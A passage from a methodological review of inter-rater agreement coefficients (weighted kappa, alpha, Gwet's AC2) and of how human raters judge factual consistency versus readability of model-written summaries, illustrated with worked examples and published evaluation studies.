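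The other paradox concerns raters with different score distributions. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) shows that when exact agreement is held fixed, unweighted kappa penalizes raters who use the categories at similar rates. It therefore seems to reward bias. The same thing can happen to A and B when they use only 4 and 5, where the weights make no difference:

| Both gave 5 | Both gave 4 | A's 4s | B's 4s | Exact agreement | Kappa |
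|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 60% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 60% | 0.29 |

Kappa is lowest when A and B give the same number of 4s, and highest when B gives three times as many as A. Between these two cases, the number of shared 4s also rises from none to two. With A's scores and exact agreement fixed, B can give more 4s only if shared 4s replace shared 5s. Kappa rises because the raters agree about the summaries that A marked down. In practice, a rater who becomes stricter usually agrees less often with the other rater, so exact agreement seldom stays fixed.

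The remaining criticism is that kappa is unstable when chance agreement is high. If chance agreement is 95%, raising exact agreement from 95% to 96% moves kappa from 0 to 0.20. Small differences can then reverse a ranking. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a collection of labelled web pages, which model is better at labelling educational level depends on whether exact agreement or kappa is used.

Two of the criteria in *Exposía* show how little data such a value can depend on. Nearly all drafts used the required template, and nearly all had an acceptable number of pages:

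| Criterion | Scores of 1 | Exact agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template used | 98% | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Number of pages | 97% | 0.98 | 0.66 |

The published figures imply that only two of the 110 template scores were 0, on different drafts. Three of the page scores were 0, two of them for the same draft. With scores this skewed, alpha depends on whether the few rare scores fall on the same items, so it is not necessarily low. Zyska and colleagues prefer uncorrected agreement for criteria like these because alpha can mislead. But alpha reflects the one difference that matters between the two criteria, while exact agreement is barely affected by it. Neither figure is at all precise with so few low scores.

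### Agreement on the middle score

Some criticisms apply specifically to quadratic weights. In *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, Warrens (2012) proved one such result for scales with an odd number of points. If one rater gives the lowest score as often as the highest, the second-lowest as often as the second-highest, and so on, then the number of items to which both raters give the middle score has no effect on quadratic kappa.

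He illustrated this with three tables of scores on a three-point scale. They differ only in how many items both raters scored 2:

| Both gave 2 | Total items | Exact agreement | Unweighted kappa | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 0.448 | 0.165 | 0.344 | 0.500 |
| 21 | 50 | 0.680 | 0.459 | 0.477 | 0.500 |
| 71 | 100 | 0.840 | 0.565 | 0.541 | 0.500 |

The squared differences between the raters add up to 22 in all three tables, since an item that both raters score 2 adds nothing. The total expected by chance is 44 in all three because one rater's scores are symmetrical, with a mean of exactly 2, and an extra pair of 2s adds nothing to the spread around that mean. With more items, both averages get smaller, but their ratio stays at one half.

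A related theorem covers cases in which quadratic kappa is 0 despite substantial agreement. In one of Warrens's examples, the raters match on 20 of 30 items, and 17 of the matches are in the middle category. The second rater gives a 1 to six items and a 3 to six others. The first rater gives each of these groups one 1, three 2s and two 3s. Linear kappa is 0.198 for this table.

Warrens concluded that researchers reporting a single index for an ordinal scale should use linear kappa. His results are a serious problem for anyone who reads quadratic kappa as a measure of how often raters agree, but less of a problem for anyone who reads it as an estimate of reliability. In the example with 30 items, the raters agree on what is average but not on what is better or worse, and a reliability of zero describes this fairly. The theorem about the middle score also requires a symmetrical distribution,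 so it does not apply when both raters' scores cluster near the top of the scale.

The paper's first worked example contains a misprint. It lists 0.84 and 0.62 as the observed and expected quadratic disagreement, but these are agreement values, with the largest penalty scaled to 1. The disagreements are 0.64 and 1.52, which give the stated kappa of 0.579. The linear figures, 0.72 and 0.528, are also agreement values.

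### Longer scales and lenient weights

Hermann Brenner and Ulrike Kliebsch found in 1996 that quadratic kappa tends to rise with the number of points on the scale. To see why, suppose that two raters use every point equally often, match on 60% of the items and differ by one point on the rest:

| Points on the scale | Unweighted kappa | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
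| 5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

On a longer scale, random pairing produces larger gaps between ratings, and squaring increases them further. Kappa should rise less steeply in practice than in the table, because one point is a smaller step on a ten-point scale and real raters would probably differ by more points. Even so, quadratic kappas from scales of different lengths are not directly comparable.

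Lower chance agreement raises kappa if observed agreement stays the same, so a long scale can lower kappa only by making the judges disagree more. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), two model judges scored the severity of errors on a nine-level scale, and quadratic kappa across 60,568 records was 0.374. The paper wrongly attributes this low value partly to the lower chance agreement on a long scale.

Quadratic weights also usually give a higher value than linear weights. Van Oest (2023), in *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter*, cites a comparison of 20 published tables, 19 of which had a higher kappa with quadratic weights. If raters never differ by more than one point, quadratic kappa is at least as high as linear kappa. It is strictly higher if they also disagree at least once and randomly pairing their scores would produce some gaps wider than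 one point. More generally, quadratic kappa tends to be higher when wide disagreements are rarer, relative to chance, than narrow ones.

Quadratic kappa is usually higher than linear kappa, but there are exceptions. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluates a system for extracting legal reasoning, reports a linear kappa of 0.91 and a quadratic kappa of 0.85 for a count of reasons for citing a source. A few large disagreements between raters could explain the lower quadratic value. On two quality scales in the same paper, quadratic kappa was higher than linear kappa (0.48 vs. 0.40 on one and 0.74 vs. 0.64 on the other).

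Van Oest says that researchers should choose the weights before they collect the data. Quadratic weights suit a study in which only major disagreements are a problem, and linear weights are reasonable when there is no reason to prefer a different penalty. He warns that researchers may misuse lenient weights to report artificially high agreement. De Raadt and colleagues cite several statisticians who advise against weighted kappa altogether because they consider the weights too arbitrary, and note that studies with different weights are generally not comparable.

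A difference between 4 and 5 on readability may well be a matter of taste. On factual consistency, the meaning of that difference depends on the instructions. If a 5 means that the summary has no unsupported statements and a 4 means that it has one, raters who give a 5 and a 4 disagree about whether there is an error. Quadratic weights on a five-point scale still give that disagreement 15/16 of the credit for a match.

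### Pooling several qualities

Researchers sometimes combine the scores for all qualities into one list and calculate a single coefficient, which can make agreement look much better than it is. Suppose raters A and B each score readability with equal numbers of 4s and 5s, and their choices are unrelated. They score factual consistency the same way, but with 1s and 2s. Quadratic kappa is 0 for each quality. In the combined list, each rater's variance is 2.50 and the covariance is 2.25, so quadratic kappa is 0.90. The raters agree that readability is higher than factual consistency, but not on which summaries are better on either quality.

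*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) reports a milder version of this. Five experts scored 30 answers from an AI assistant that chemists at AstraZeneca use. Fleiss's kappa was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevancy, structural clarity and scope adherence, an average of about 0.3 across the four qualities. When the scores for all four were pooled, Fleiss's kappa was 0.54 and the average pairwise weighted kappa was 0.59. Granqvist and colleagues explain that differences between the qualities raise the pooled figure, and they recommend interpreting each quality separately.

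Their scope criterion used the labels "below target", "on target" and "above target", so the two ends are opposite failures rather than the worst and best scores. Weighted kappa assumes that the points run from less to more of one quality, so the paper says that it is not strictly appropriate here. The experts also read the criterion very differently, with one marking a single answer as below target and another marking 13.

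When a study pools summaries from several models, a difference in quality between the models is a real difference between items, and raters who detect it deserve some credit. But adding a weak model widens the spread of scores and raises kappa, even if the raters cannot tell one good summary from another. A pooled kappa therefore provides little evidence of agreement on the best model's output.

### Alternatives to quadratic kappa

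Warrens describes linear kappa as a weighted average of ordinary kappas, one for each way of cutting the scale in two between neighbouring scores. Each kappa measures agreement on whether an item scores above or below the cut, and is weighted by its own denominator.

For the first ten summaries, kappa is 0.375 for the cut between 1 and 2, 1 between 2 and 3, 0.783 between 3 and 4, and 0.615 between 4 and 5. The weighted average is 0.74. The separate values are more informative than the average because they show that A and B agree perfectly on which summaries score below 3, but much less on which of those deserve a 1. A study that only needs to separate acceptable summaries from unacceptable ones could report the kappa for that cut alone.

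Raw quadratic agreement, the measure that Zyska and colleagues emphasize, does not correct for chance. It is one minus the ratio of the average squared difference to the largest possible squared difference, which is 16 on a five-point scale. A restricted range barely changes it, but it is high for almost any pair of raters. Across the 36 criteria for student proposals, it averaged 0.79, while alpha averaged 0.20. The average is also hard to interpret because the criteria had scales of different lengths. A one-point disagreement gives an agreement of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2.

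A simpler measure, with no correction for chance, is the share of items on which raters differ by at most one point. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) reports it alongside quadratic kappa for literature reviews by graduate students, because scores on the ten-point scale clustered around the mean. The measure works less well on short scales. Raters who use only 4 and 5 cannot differ by more than one point, so their agreement on this measure is always 100%.

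Kilem Gwet proposed a different chance correction. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, introduced a coefficient called AC1 for unordered categories, as an answer to the kappa paradoxes. It uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement as

Pe = (sum of π(1 − π)) / (K − 1)

Here K is the number of points on the scale, and π is the share of all scores that fall on a given point. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that this estimate cannot exceed 0.5, even if some raters score at random. The weighted version, AC2, multiplies the estimate by the sum of all agreement weights divided by K, which is 3.75 for quadratic weights on a five-point scale.

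When nearly all scores fall on one point, Gwet's estimate of chance agreement approaches 0, while kappa's approaches 1. The two coefficients therefore move in opposite directions as the range of scores narrows. Vach and Gerke argue in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that the coefficients compare observed agreement with conceptually different things, so one cannot replace the other.

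The table below shows the values of the measures for the examples so far, with quadratic weights for AC2. The last row shows the results for the two raters from the opening section who scored readability at random.

| Raters | Exact agreement | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa | AC2 | Raw quadratic agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten summaries, wide range | 60% | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
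| Ten summaries, restricted range | 60% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| B one point stricter, wide range | 0% | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| B one point stricter, restricted range | 0% | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Random 4s and 5s | 68% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

AC2 and raw quadratic agreement are both close to 1 for the random raters, which is a strong reason not to use either as the only evidence that raters can judge readability. Gwet's correction makes more sense when other evidence shows that the raters are competent and the items are alike, which AC2 cannot show. AC2 can still show whether the scores are close enough for the choice of rater to make little practical difference.

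The table also bears on P. Graham and R. Jackson's 1993 complaint that quadratic kappa behaves like a measure of association. When the range is wide and B is stricter, the raters never give the same score, yet quadratic kappa is 0.71. Unweighted kappa is −0.23. Linear kappa falls more than quadratic kappa when B is stricter, but just as far when the range is narrow. No coefficient can make up for items that barely differ. Researchers can include items that clearly vary in quality, or publish both raters' score distributions with the coefficient to show how narrow the range was.

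### Verbal labels for kappa

Many papers describe kappa values in words using a scheme that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists the labels as "poor" for values up to 0, "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80, and "almost perfect" above that. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a guide.

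Papers use the labels inconsistently. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a study of essay scoring, calls everything from 0 to 0.2 "poor", which Landis and Koch called "slight". *ERRORQUAKE* describes 0.374 as "fair–moderate", although it falls within "fair". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the labels for Gwet's AC1 because its values are not comparable with kappa's.

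Even for kappa, the verbal labels don't account for factors other than the quality of the rating. Agreement on the first ten summaries is "moderate" with no weights, "substantial" with linear weights and "almost perfect" with quadratic weights. With quadratic weights, the same six matches and four one-point differences are "almost perfect" when the scores cover a wide range and "slight" when the range is restricted.

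Sampling error can also move a study's coefficient from one band to another. The bands are mostly 0.20 wide, and even the rather optimistic interval for the first ten summaries, 0.77 to 1.01, spans two of them. A reader learns more from a plain description of the restricted set than from a band label: A and B matched on 60% of the summaries, never differed by more than one point, and gave no rating below 4.

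## What raters are asked when they judge consistency and readability

Raters can also disagree because they interpret the same criterion differently. Suppose rater A marks a summary down for any statement that does not appear in the article, while rater B marks it down only for statements that the article contradicts. They will sometimes give the same summary different scores, even if both read it carefully. Rating forms often allow either interpretation because they name a quality without defining it precisely.

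The name of a quality is a poor guide to what raters were asked to judge. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) describes a survey of papers from 2000 to 2019 that found more than 200 names for only 71 different qualities of generated text. Different qualities can also have similar names. When Yang and colleagues sorted the qualities that researchers had measured, automatic matching of similar names often merged distinct qualities, such as factual correctness and factual consistency, so they had language models classify each quality instead.

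Belz and colleagues group qualities partly by what the rater compares the text with. Raters judge readability and fluency from the text alone, and consistency by comparing the text with its input, which for a summary is the source.

### The steps in each judgement

Suppose the key passage of the article about the library reads:

> The town library reopened on Monday, eight months after the flood. The water ruined about 4,000 books. Repairs cost £600,000, and the insurer paid half. A new barrier may protect the building from another flood. Maria Holt, the head librarian, said the library would open four days a week instead of six until it could hire more staff.

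A model summarizes the article in five sentences:

> The town library reopened on Monday, eight months after the flood. The water ruined about 4,000 books. The insurer paid half of the £600,000 repair bill. A new barrier may protect the building from another flood. Head librarian Maria Holt said the library would open only four days a week for now.

To score readability, a rater reads the summary and rates how easy it was to read. The rater does not need the article, and reading it first could distort the score, because a muddled sentence seems clearer to someone who already knows what it means. *HighRES* (2019), a method for evaluating summaries, therefore shows raters only the summary when they score clarity and fluency. It also puts the two qualities on separate screens so that one score does not influence the other.

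Scoring factual consistency takes at least four steps:

1. The rater finds the claims. The last sentence of the summary contains four: Holt is the head librarian, she made this statement, the library will open four days a week, and the arrangement is temporary.
2. The rater looks for the evidence on each claim in the source. It may be in several places, or there may be none.
3. The rater decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
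4. The rater combines the verdicts into one score.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, gave raters a similar procedure. Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers written from reference material by Gemma-7b, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed commercial model released in 2024. Raters read the question, the answer and the material, highlighted the phrases relevant to each sentence of the answer, and then labeled the sentence. If two passages conflicted, raters had to consider which was more recent or more authoritative. Finding the relevant phrases could alone be a lot of work, since the material averaged about 9,300 characters and reached 94,000.

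Their raters gave each sentence one label, which had to cover all four claims in a sentence like the one about Holt. Some researchers instead ask raters to judge each claim separately.

### Support from the source and truth about the world

Many researchers call factual consistency "faithfulness". A strict version requires entailment, which means that a claim must be true if everything in the source is true. Huidrom (2025) uses this standard in *Generation of Semantically Consistent Text and Its Evaluation*, a thesis on turning structured data into text, and sorts errors by how an editor would fix them. The editor would add something to fix an omission, remove something to fix an addition, and replace something to fix a substitution.

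The thesis defines a consistent text as one that conveys nothing beyond its input. A text that leaves something out can still meet that definition, but Huidrom also counts omissions as consistency errors. This rule makes sense for a text that should report everything in a table of data, but is harder to apply to a summary, which has to leave things out.

In 2021 Hannah Rashkin and colleagues at Google proposed a related test for attribution, called "attributable to identified sources". The rater first checks that a statement makes sense on its own. If nobody can tell what "it" refers to in "She said it would help", for example, the rater does not go on to judge attribution. If the statement is clear, the rater puts "According to this source" in front of it and asks whether an ordinary reader would accept the result.

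Factual correctness is whether a statement is true of the world. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define both standards formally for answers to trivia questions, where R is a short reference answer and c is any claim in the model's answer:

- An answer is unfaithful if R ⊭ c for at least one claim, meaning that the reference does not give enough evidence for it.
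- An answer is factually incorrect if, for at least one claim, either R ⊨ ¬c, meaning that the reference contradicts it, or c is a specific, checkable claim that is false.

An answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is unfaithful but factually correct. For example, if the question is what colour a clear sky is and the reference is "Blue", the answer "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" is unfaithful but correct. If the question is what the capital of France is and the reference is "Paris", both "Lyon" and "Paris, founded in 1887" fail both tests. "I am not sure" passes both because it makes no claim about the capital.

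Valjakka and colleagues had raters apply the second standard to 900 answers from three small open models released in 2024. A rater read the question, picked out the specific claims in the answer, read the reference, checked each claim and then labelled the whole answer. If the reference did not settle a claim, the rater could consult Wikipedia or search the web. Valjakka and colleagues object to treating a one-word reference as if it contained everything true that an answer could mention, but they don't object to faithfulness as a standard for summaries.

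Even this version of correctness depends partly on the reference. If the reference is wrong, a true answer that contradicts it counts as an error. For the opposite case, Chen and colleagues tell raters to accept a statement that the article supports, even if it is well known to be false.

Terms also vary between studies. *AraHalluEval* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), which evaluates 12 models in Arabic, counts a failure to follow instructions or any non-Arabic word as a faithfulness error. For summaries, it lists fabricated information under factuality, although other researchers would call such information unfaithful to the source.

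### Borderline cases

The library summary deserves a 5 for factual consistency under almost any definition. The table below shows how various changes might affect the score. A 4 means a slight fault, a 3 means one clear fault, a 2 means several clear faults, and a 1 means the summary seriously misleads the reader.

| Change to the summary | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|
| Adds that the library dates from 1911, which is true but not in the article | 3 | 5 |
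| Adds that the town paid the other £300,000 | 3 | 5 |
| Leaves out the shorter opening hours | 3 | 5 |
| Says the water ruined "much of the collection", not about 4,000 books | 3 | 5 |
| Says the barrier "will" protect the building, not "may" | 3 | 4 |
| Adds that the flood killed two people, which is false | 1 | 4 |
| Gives the day as Tuesday, the gap as nine months and the librarian's name as Marta | 2 | 4 |

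Raters can disagree about a true statement that the source does not contain. The strict rater penalizes the date of 1911 because nothing in the article supports it. The lenient rater accepts it because they already know it is right or look it up. Chen and colleagues let raters look up general terms and concepts, but not specific events, dates or people. In one of their examples, an article mentions someone called Docter, and the model's answer calls him Pete Docter, the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar. Their guidelines treat the added detail as unsupported, even though it is accurate.

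The amount follows from the article, since half of £600,000 is £300,000. It is plausible that the town paid it, but the article doesn't establish this, because a charity or the national government could have paid instead. Chen and colleagues allow raters to do arithmetic and draw conclusions from the text, so raters can accept the amount, but they still have to judge how safe the conclusion about the town is.

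If the summary leaves out the sentence about opening hours, every remaining statement is still supported, but a reader would probably assume that normal service had resumed. A rule that covers only what the summary contains cannot detect this omission. Alansari and Luqman's scale for summaries penalizes omissions.

Raters can disagree about a vague paraphrase. The article does not give the size of the collection, so 4,000 books might be most of it or a small part. The strict rater finds no support for "much", while the lenient rater considers it a fair description of a large loss. Under the correctness rule of Valjakka and colleagues, a vague statement is an error only if it contradicts the reference or includes a specific false detail.

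When the article says "may protect" and the summary says "will protect", the strict rater counts a clear fault because the first does not entail the second, while the lenient rater sees a slight exaggeration. Raters also need instructions for hedges that the model adds. "Two people may have died" is a weaker claim than "two people died", but the article supports neither.

The lenient rater gives both summaries a 4. The one with the invented deaths gets it because four of its five sentences are completely accurate, and the one with three small errors gets it because the main story is intact. A rater who only counted errors would prefer the summary with the deaths, while one who weighed how serious the errors were would prefer the other.

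The strict and lenient scores differ by two or three points on most of these summaries, so even a few such summaries can lower quadratic kappa considerably.

### Labels for individual sentences

Chen and colleagues use four labels, which closely follow those of an earlier benchmark called FACTS Grounding:

- **Supported:** the article agrees with the sentence and backs it up.
- **Contradicted:** the article directly conflicts with the sentence.
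- **Not Mentioned:** the article neither confirms nor refutes the sentence.
- **Supplementary:** the sentence does not bear on the question, such as "The answer is based on my understanding of the article."

The table below applies these labels and the other published rules to the altered library summaries. The last column shows the result if the article is the reference and nobody died in the flood.

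| Change | Entailment | Attribution | Four labels | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates from 1911 | Error | Error | Not Mentioned | No error |
| Town paid the rest | Error | Depends on the reader | Supported or Not Mentioned | Depends on who paid |
| Opening hours left out | No error | No error | All Supported | No error |
| "Much of the collection" | Error | Depends on the reader | Supported or Not Mentioned | No error |
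| Barrier "will" protect | Error | Error | Probably Not Mentioned | No error |
| Two deaths | Error | Error | Not Mentioned | Error |
| Wrong day, gap and name | Error | Error | Contradicted | Error |

The rules agree fully only on the last two rows and on the omission, which none of them catches. Elsewhere, a rater's verdict can depend on which rule the researchers chose, and on some rows it can also depend on the rater's judgement.

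The guidelines for the four labels do not mention hedges, but one of their examples suggests that some changes in emphasis are acceptable. In that example, the passage says people often describe the Battle of Gettysburg as the war's turning point. The model's answer says it is "widely regarded" as the turning point, and the expected label is Supported.

The boundary between Contradicted and Not Mentioned can also be unclear. In another example, an article dated 1 August 2024 gives a bank's share price for that day, and the answer gives the same price for 8 August. The expected label is Contradicted because the date is wrong. But a rater could reasonably choose Not Mentioned, since an article from 1 August cannot show what the price was a week later.

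### Combining the verdicts

Chen and colleagues give a whole answer the strictest label that any of its sentences received. Contradicted is the strictest, followed by Not Mentioned, and either one makes the answer unfaithful. In the Gettysburg example, the passage supports the first and last of the answer's three sentences. The second sentence puts casualties at more than 50,000, but the passage gives no number, so the whole answer is unfaithful even though the figure is close to common estimates.

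The labels are ordered by type of error, not by seriousness, so a minor error can get a stricter label than a serious one. In the library example, the wrong weekday is labeled Contradicted, while the invented deaths are labeled Not Mentioned, which is less strict. This makes no difference when the labels are reduced to faithful or unfaithful, because both summaries fail. But it would affect a weighted kappa that treated the labels as points on an ordinal scale.

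Other benchmarks have a category for answers that are mostly right. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) evaluated 17 models on 827 Arabic questions. They call an answer partially hallucinated if it gets the main point right but adds made-up facts, and they classify such answers as non-hallucinated. "Paris, founded in 1887" would fall into this category, whereas Valjakka and colleagues label it a hallucination. A study's published hallucination rate therefore depends partly on how it classifies correct answers with false details.

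*AraHalluEval* defines each point on its scale for summaries in words. A 5 requires complete accuracy with no omissions. A 4 allows minor inaccuracies or stylistic issues as long as all the major facts are correct. A 3 is for omissions or distortions that affect the meaning, a 2 for many incorrect or missing facts, and a 1 for major hallucinations or contradictions. The library summary with three trivial errors would probably get a 4, and the one with invented deaths a 1.

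Raters still have to interpret these descriptions. Every summary omits something, so raters must decide which omissions matter before giving a 5. The same study also measures hallucination density, based on the proportions of correct and incorrect facts in a summary, so that longer summaries are not penalized. Ranking the two library summaries by density would reverse their order, because one contains a single false claim and the other contains three.

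### Readability, fluency and comprehensibility

Readability takes fewer steps to judge than consistency, but the term is no clearer. Belz and colleagues distinguish several qualities that researchers often treat as the same. Grammaticality is the absence of grammatical errors. Readability is how easy a text is to read, and tends to be higher with short, common words and simple sentences. Fluency is how well the text flows, without making the reader stop. Understandability is whether a reader can understand the text at all, and clarity is whether the reader can do so easily.

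A text can do well on one of these and badly on another:

| Text | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "The library opened. The library was wet. The library is dry." | Readability | Fluency |
| "Following remediation of the inundated premises, the institution has recommenced operations." | Grammaticality | Readability |
| "Library open again Monday, eight month after flood." | Comprehensibility | Grammaticality |
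| "She told her that it would help if it came back." | Grammaticality | Clarity |

Published definitions of fluency differ. Belz and colleagues quote three papers from 2020 that all measured "fluency". One gave no real definition, another meant correct grammar and syntax, and the third meant correct grammar and logic. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which proposes criteria for evaluating explanations, notes that studies of machine translation almost never gave raters a proper definition of fluency. In *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), a set of difficult questions for models, fluent text must be easy to read and free of awkward phrasing that might suggest a machine or a non-native speaker wrote it, so a rater could mark down a clear question because it sounds like a chatbot.

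Definitions of readability can be just as broad. One in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), a study of model judges, covers grammar, natural writing, clear meaning, logic and how well the text fits its context. A shorter version in the same study covers only whether the text is readable. "Correctness" is even less clear as a term. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), a survey, lists one definition based on agreement with the truth and another based on agreement with the rules of grammar. A correctness score could therefore measure either of the two qualities this comparison is meant to separate.

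Readability also depends on the reader. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade that a text requires:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"The library reopened on Monday" has five words and ten syllables, which gives it a grade of about 10. "Monday library the on reopened" gets the same grade, because the formula doesn't account for word order. It doesn't account for the reader either. *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation* (İlgen and Hattab, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which simpler health texts raised correct recall from 33% to 59%, with the largest gains among people with less education or limited English. A rater with a degree may find the original and simplified texts equally easy and give them the same score.

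İlgen and Hattab want evaluations of health texts to cover five aspects of readability: clarity, trustworthiness, tone, cultural relevance, and whether readers can act on the information. Their argument about tone is persuasive, since a condescending leaflet may put patients off even if it is simple. But they had not yet tested the framework, and including trustworthiness makes readability harder to separate from consistency. They would measure trustworthiness partly by whether a text names its sources, which is close to what a rater checks when judging attribution.

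Some researchers try to keep judgments of consistency and readability separate. Chen and colleagues tell raters not to penalize a supported statement for poor fluency or coherence. *AraHalluEval* counts a grammatical error as a hallucination only if it causes a misunderstanding. But the five-point scale in *AraHalluEval* mentions stylistic issues in its description of a 4, so a rater could still lower a consistency score because of the writing.

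The qualities can also mix in the other direction, as they did in *ReproHum #0033-3* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024), which repeated a fluency evaluation from 2022. Two raters scored 300 definitions of scientific terms, which three systems had generated before ChatGPT existed. The form asked "How fluent is this definition?" on a scale from 1 ("Not at all") to 4 ("Very"), with a few examples. Li and colleagues had to write new examples because they did not have the original instructions for fluency.

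One rater found fluency very ambiguous and had treated factual accuracy as part of it. Both raters said that stray punctuation had lowered their scores for otherwise very fluent definitions. The three systems ranked in the same order as in the original study, but all scored lower, and the best one's average fell from 3.71 to 3.02.

The definition of fluency may not explain the whole drop. The original raters were trained, and one was an author of the original paper. They also knew that factuality was evaluated separately, so they had less reason to consider it when scoring fluency. The new raters scored only fluency and had nowhere else on the form to record that a definition read smoothly but was wrong.

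## Whether raters agree less on consistency than on readability

Several studies found that raters agree less on factual consistency than on readability, as expected if consistency takes more steps to judge and has more competing definitions. Others found no gap or higher agreement on consistency, and in one large study from Google the result depends on which agreement coefficient is used.

### One set of ratings, two answers

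*SEAHORSE* (2023) is a collection of 96,645 rated summaries in six languages. Eight models generated most of them, and people wrote the rest. The models range from small versions of T5 to the 540-billion-parameter PaLM (2022), so all of them predate the current generation. Trained, full-time raters answered yes, no or unsure to six questions about each summary. They first saw only the summary and judged whether it was comprehensible, free of unnecessary repetition, and grammatical. They then saw the article and judged attribution (whether the article supports everything in the summary), coverage of the main ideas, and conciseness.

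Most summaries had one rater, but some had three. On those with three, pairs of raters gave the same answer 73% of the time for attribution and 89% of the time for grammar. Agreement was higher for grammar in all six languages, by between 9 percentage points (Spanish) and 26 (English). But Krippendorff's alpha was lower for grammar (0.35) than for attribution (0.47).

Rearranging the formula for alpha gives the disagreement that chance would produce:

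expected disagreement = (1 − pairwise agreement) / (1 − alpha)

Raters who answered at random, at the same overall rates, would disagree about 51% of the time on attribution (0.27/0.53) and about 17% of the time on grammar (0.11/0.65). The real raters disagreed about half as often as chance on attribution and about two thirds as often on grammar.

These values are approximate because the agreement figures average over languages. With only two answers, expected disagreement can barely exceed 0.50, so 0.51 is slightly too high. The rates at which raters answered yes fit the same picture:

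| Question | Yes answers, lowest and highest system | Pairwise agreement | Alpha | Implied expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | 71% to 99% | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| No unnecessary repetition | 43% to 98% | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Grammatical | 59% to 95% | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Attributable to the article | 27% to 71% | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Suppose two raters answer yes or no for a hundred summaries. The grammar figures imply that each rater faults about nine. Both fault the same four, and they disagree on eleven others. When one rater sees bad grammar, the other agrees about 40% of the time. For attribution, each rater faults about half the summaries, and when one does, the other agrees about 73% of the time. The high raw agreement on grammar comes mostly from summaries in which neither rater saw anything wrong.

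The order of the questions probably widened this difference. Raters who found a summary incomprehensible skipped the remaining questions, which removed many of the summaries with the worst grammar.

*SEAHORSE* describes alpha as following the same trend as pairwise agreement, except for grammar. But alpha for comprehensibility is only 0.02 higher than for attribution. Of the three questions about the text alone, only repetition has a clearly higher alpha, and it is a narrower quality than readability. Alpha for repetition is high despite the skewed distribution because the raters mostly identified the same summaries as repetitive.

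### Lower agreement on consistency

Few studies publish quadratic-weighted kappa for both consistency and readability, but *CiteBench* (2022) does. It tests systems on writing the passage in which one scientific paper cites others. Three raters scored 150 passages from 1 to 5 for readability and consistency. The passages came from LexRank, which copies sentences, and two versions of LED, a model that predates ChatGPT. On a subsample of 50 passages, quadratic kappa was about 0.50 for readability and between 0.18 and 0.42 for consistency, depending on the pair of raters.

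This is the most direct evidence that raters agree less on consistency than on readability, but it is not strong. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, a 95% interval around 0.50 with 50 items runs from about 0.25 to 0.70, which includes the best pair's value for consistency. The passages were also mostly inconsistent. The best average consistency score was 2.36, and no system scored above 3, while the best average for readability was 4.32. Scores can bunch at the bottom of a scale, so a restricted range may explain part of the gap.

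A restricted range is less likely to explain the results of *Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2022), which evaluated paragraph-length answers from systems built on BART, a model released in 2019. Fifteen computer science researchers and students rated the answers, three per answer, from 1 to 3 for fluency, relevance and factual correctness. The raters checked facts against Wikipedia, other web pages and a reference answer, so they judged whether answers were true rather than whether they were consistent with a fixed source.

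Su and colleagues measured agreement on which of two systems gave the better answer, with ties allowed. They made three comparisons of 50 questions each:

| Comparison | Fleiss's kappa, fluency | Fleiss's kappa, correctness |
|---|---|---|
| New system against a strong rival | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Test of the component that finds evidence | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Test of the additional training | 0.62 | 0.08 |

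Correctness scores varied more than fluency scores, with variances of 0.45 to 0.64 against 0.14 to 0.28, although some of the extra variance may itself be disagreement. Raters' preferences between the new system and its rival allow a better check. On fluency, raters favoured the new system in 26% of comparisons and the rival in 12%, with 62% tied. On correctness, they favoured the new system in 62% and the rival in 4%, with 34% tied. If individual raters chose at these rates, two of them would match by chance 47% of the time on fluency and 50% on correctness. Because these rates are so close, the gap between the kappas of 0.65 for fluency and 0.47 for correctness reflects a real difference in how often the raters matched, which was about 81% of the time on fluency and 74% on correctness.

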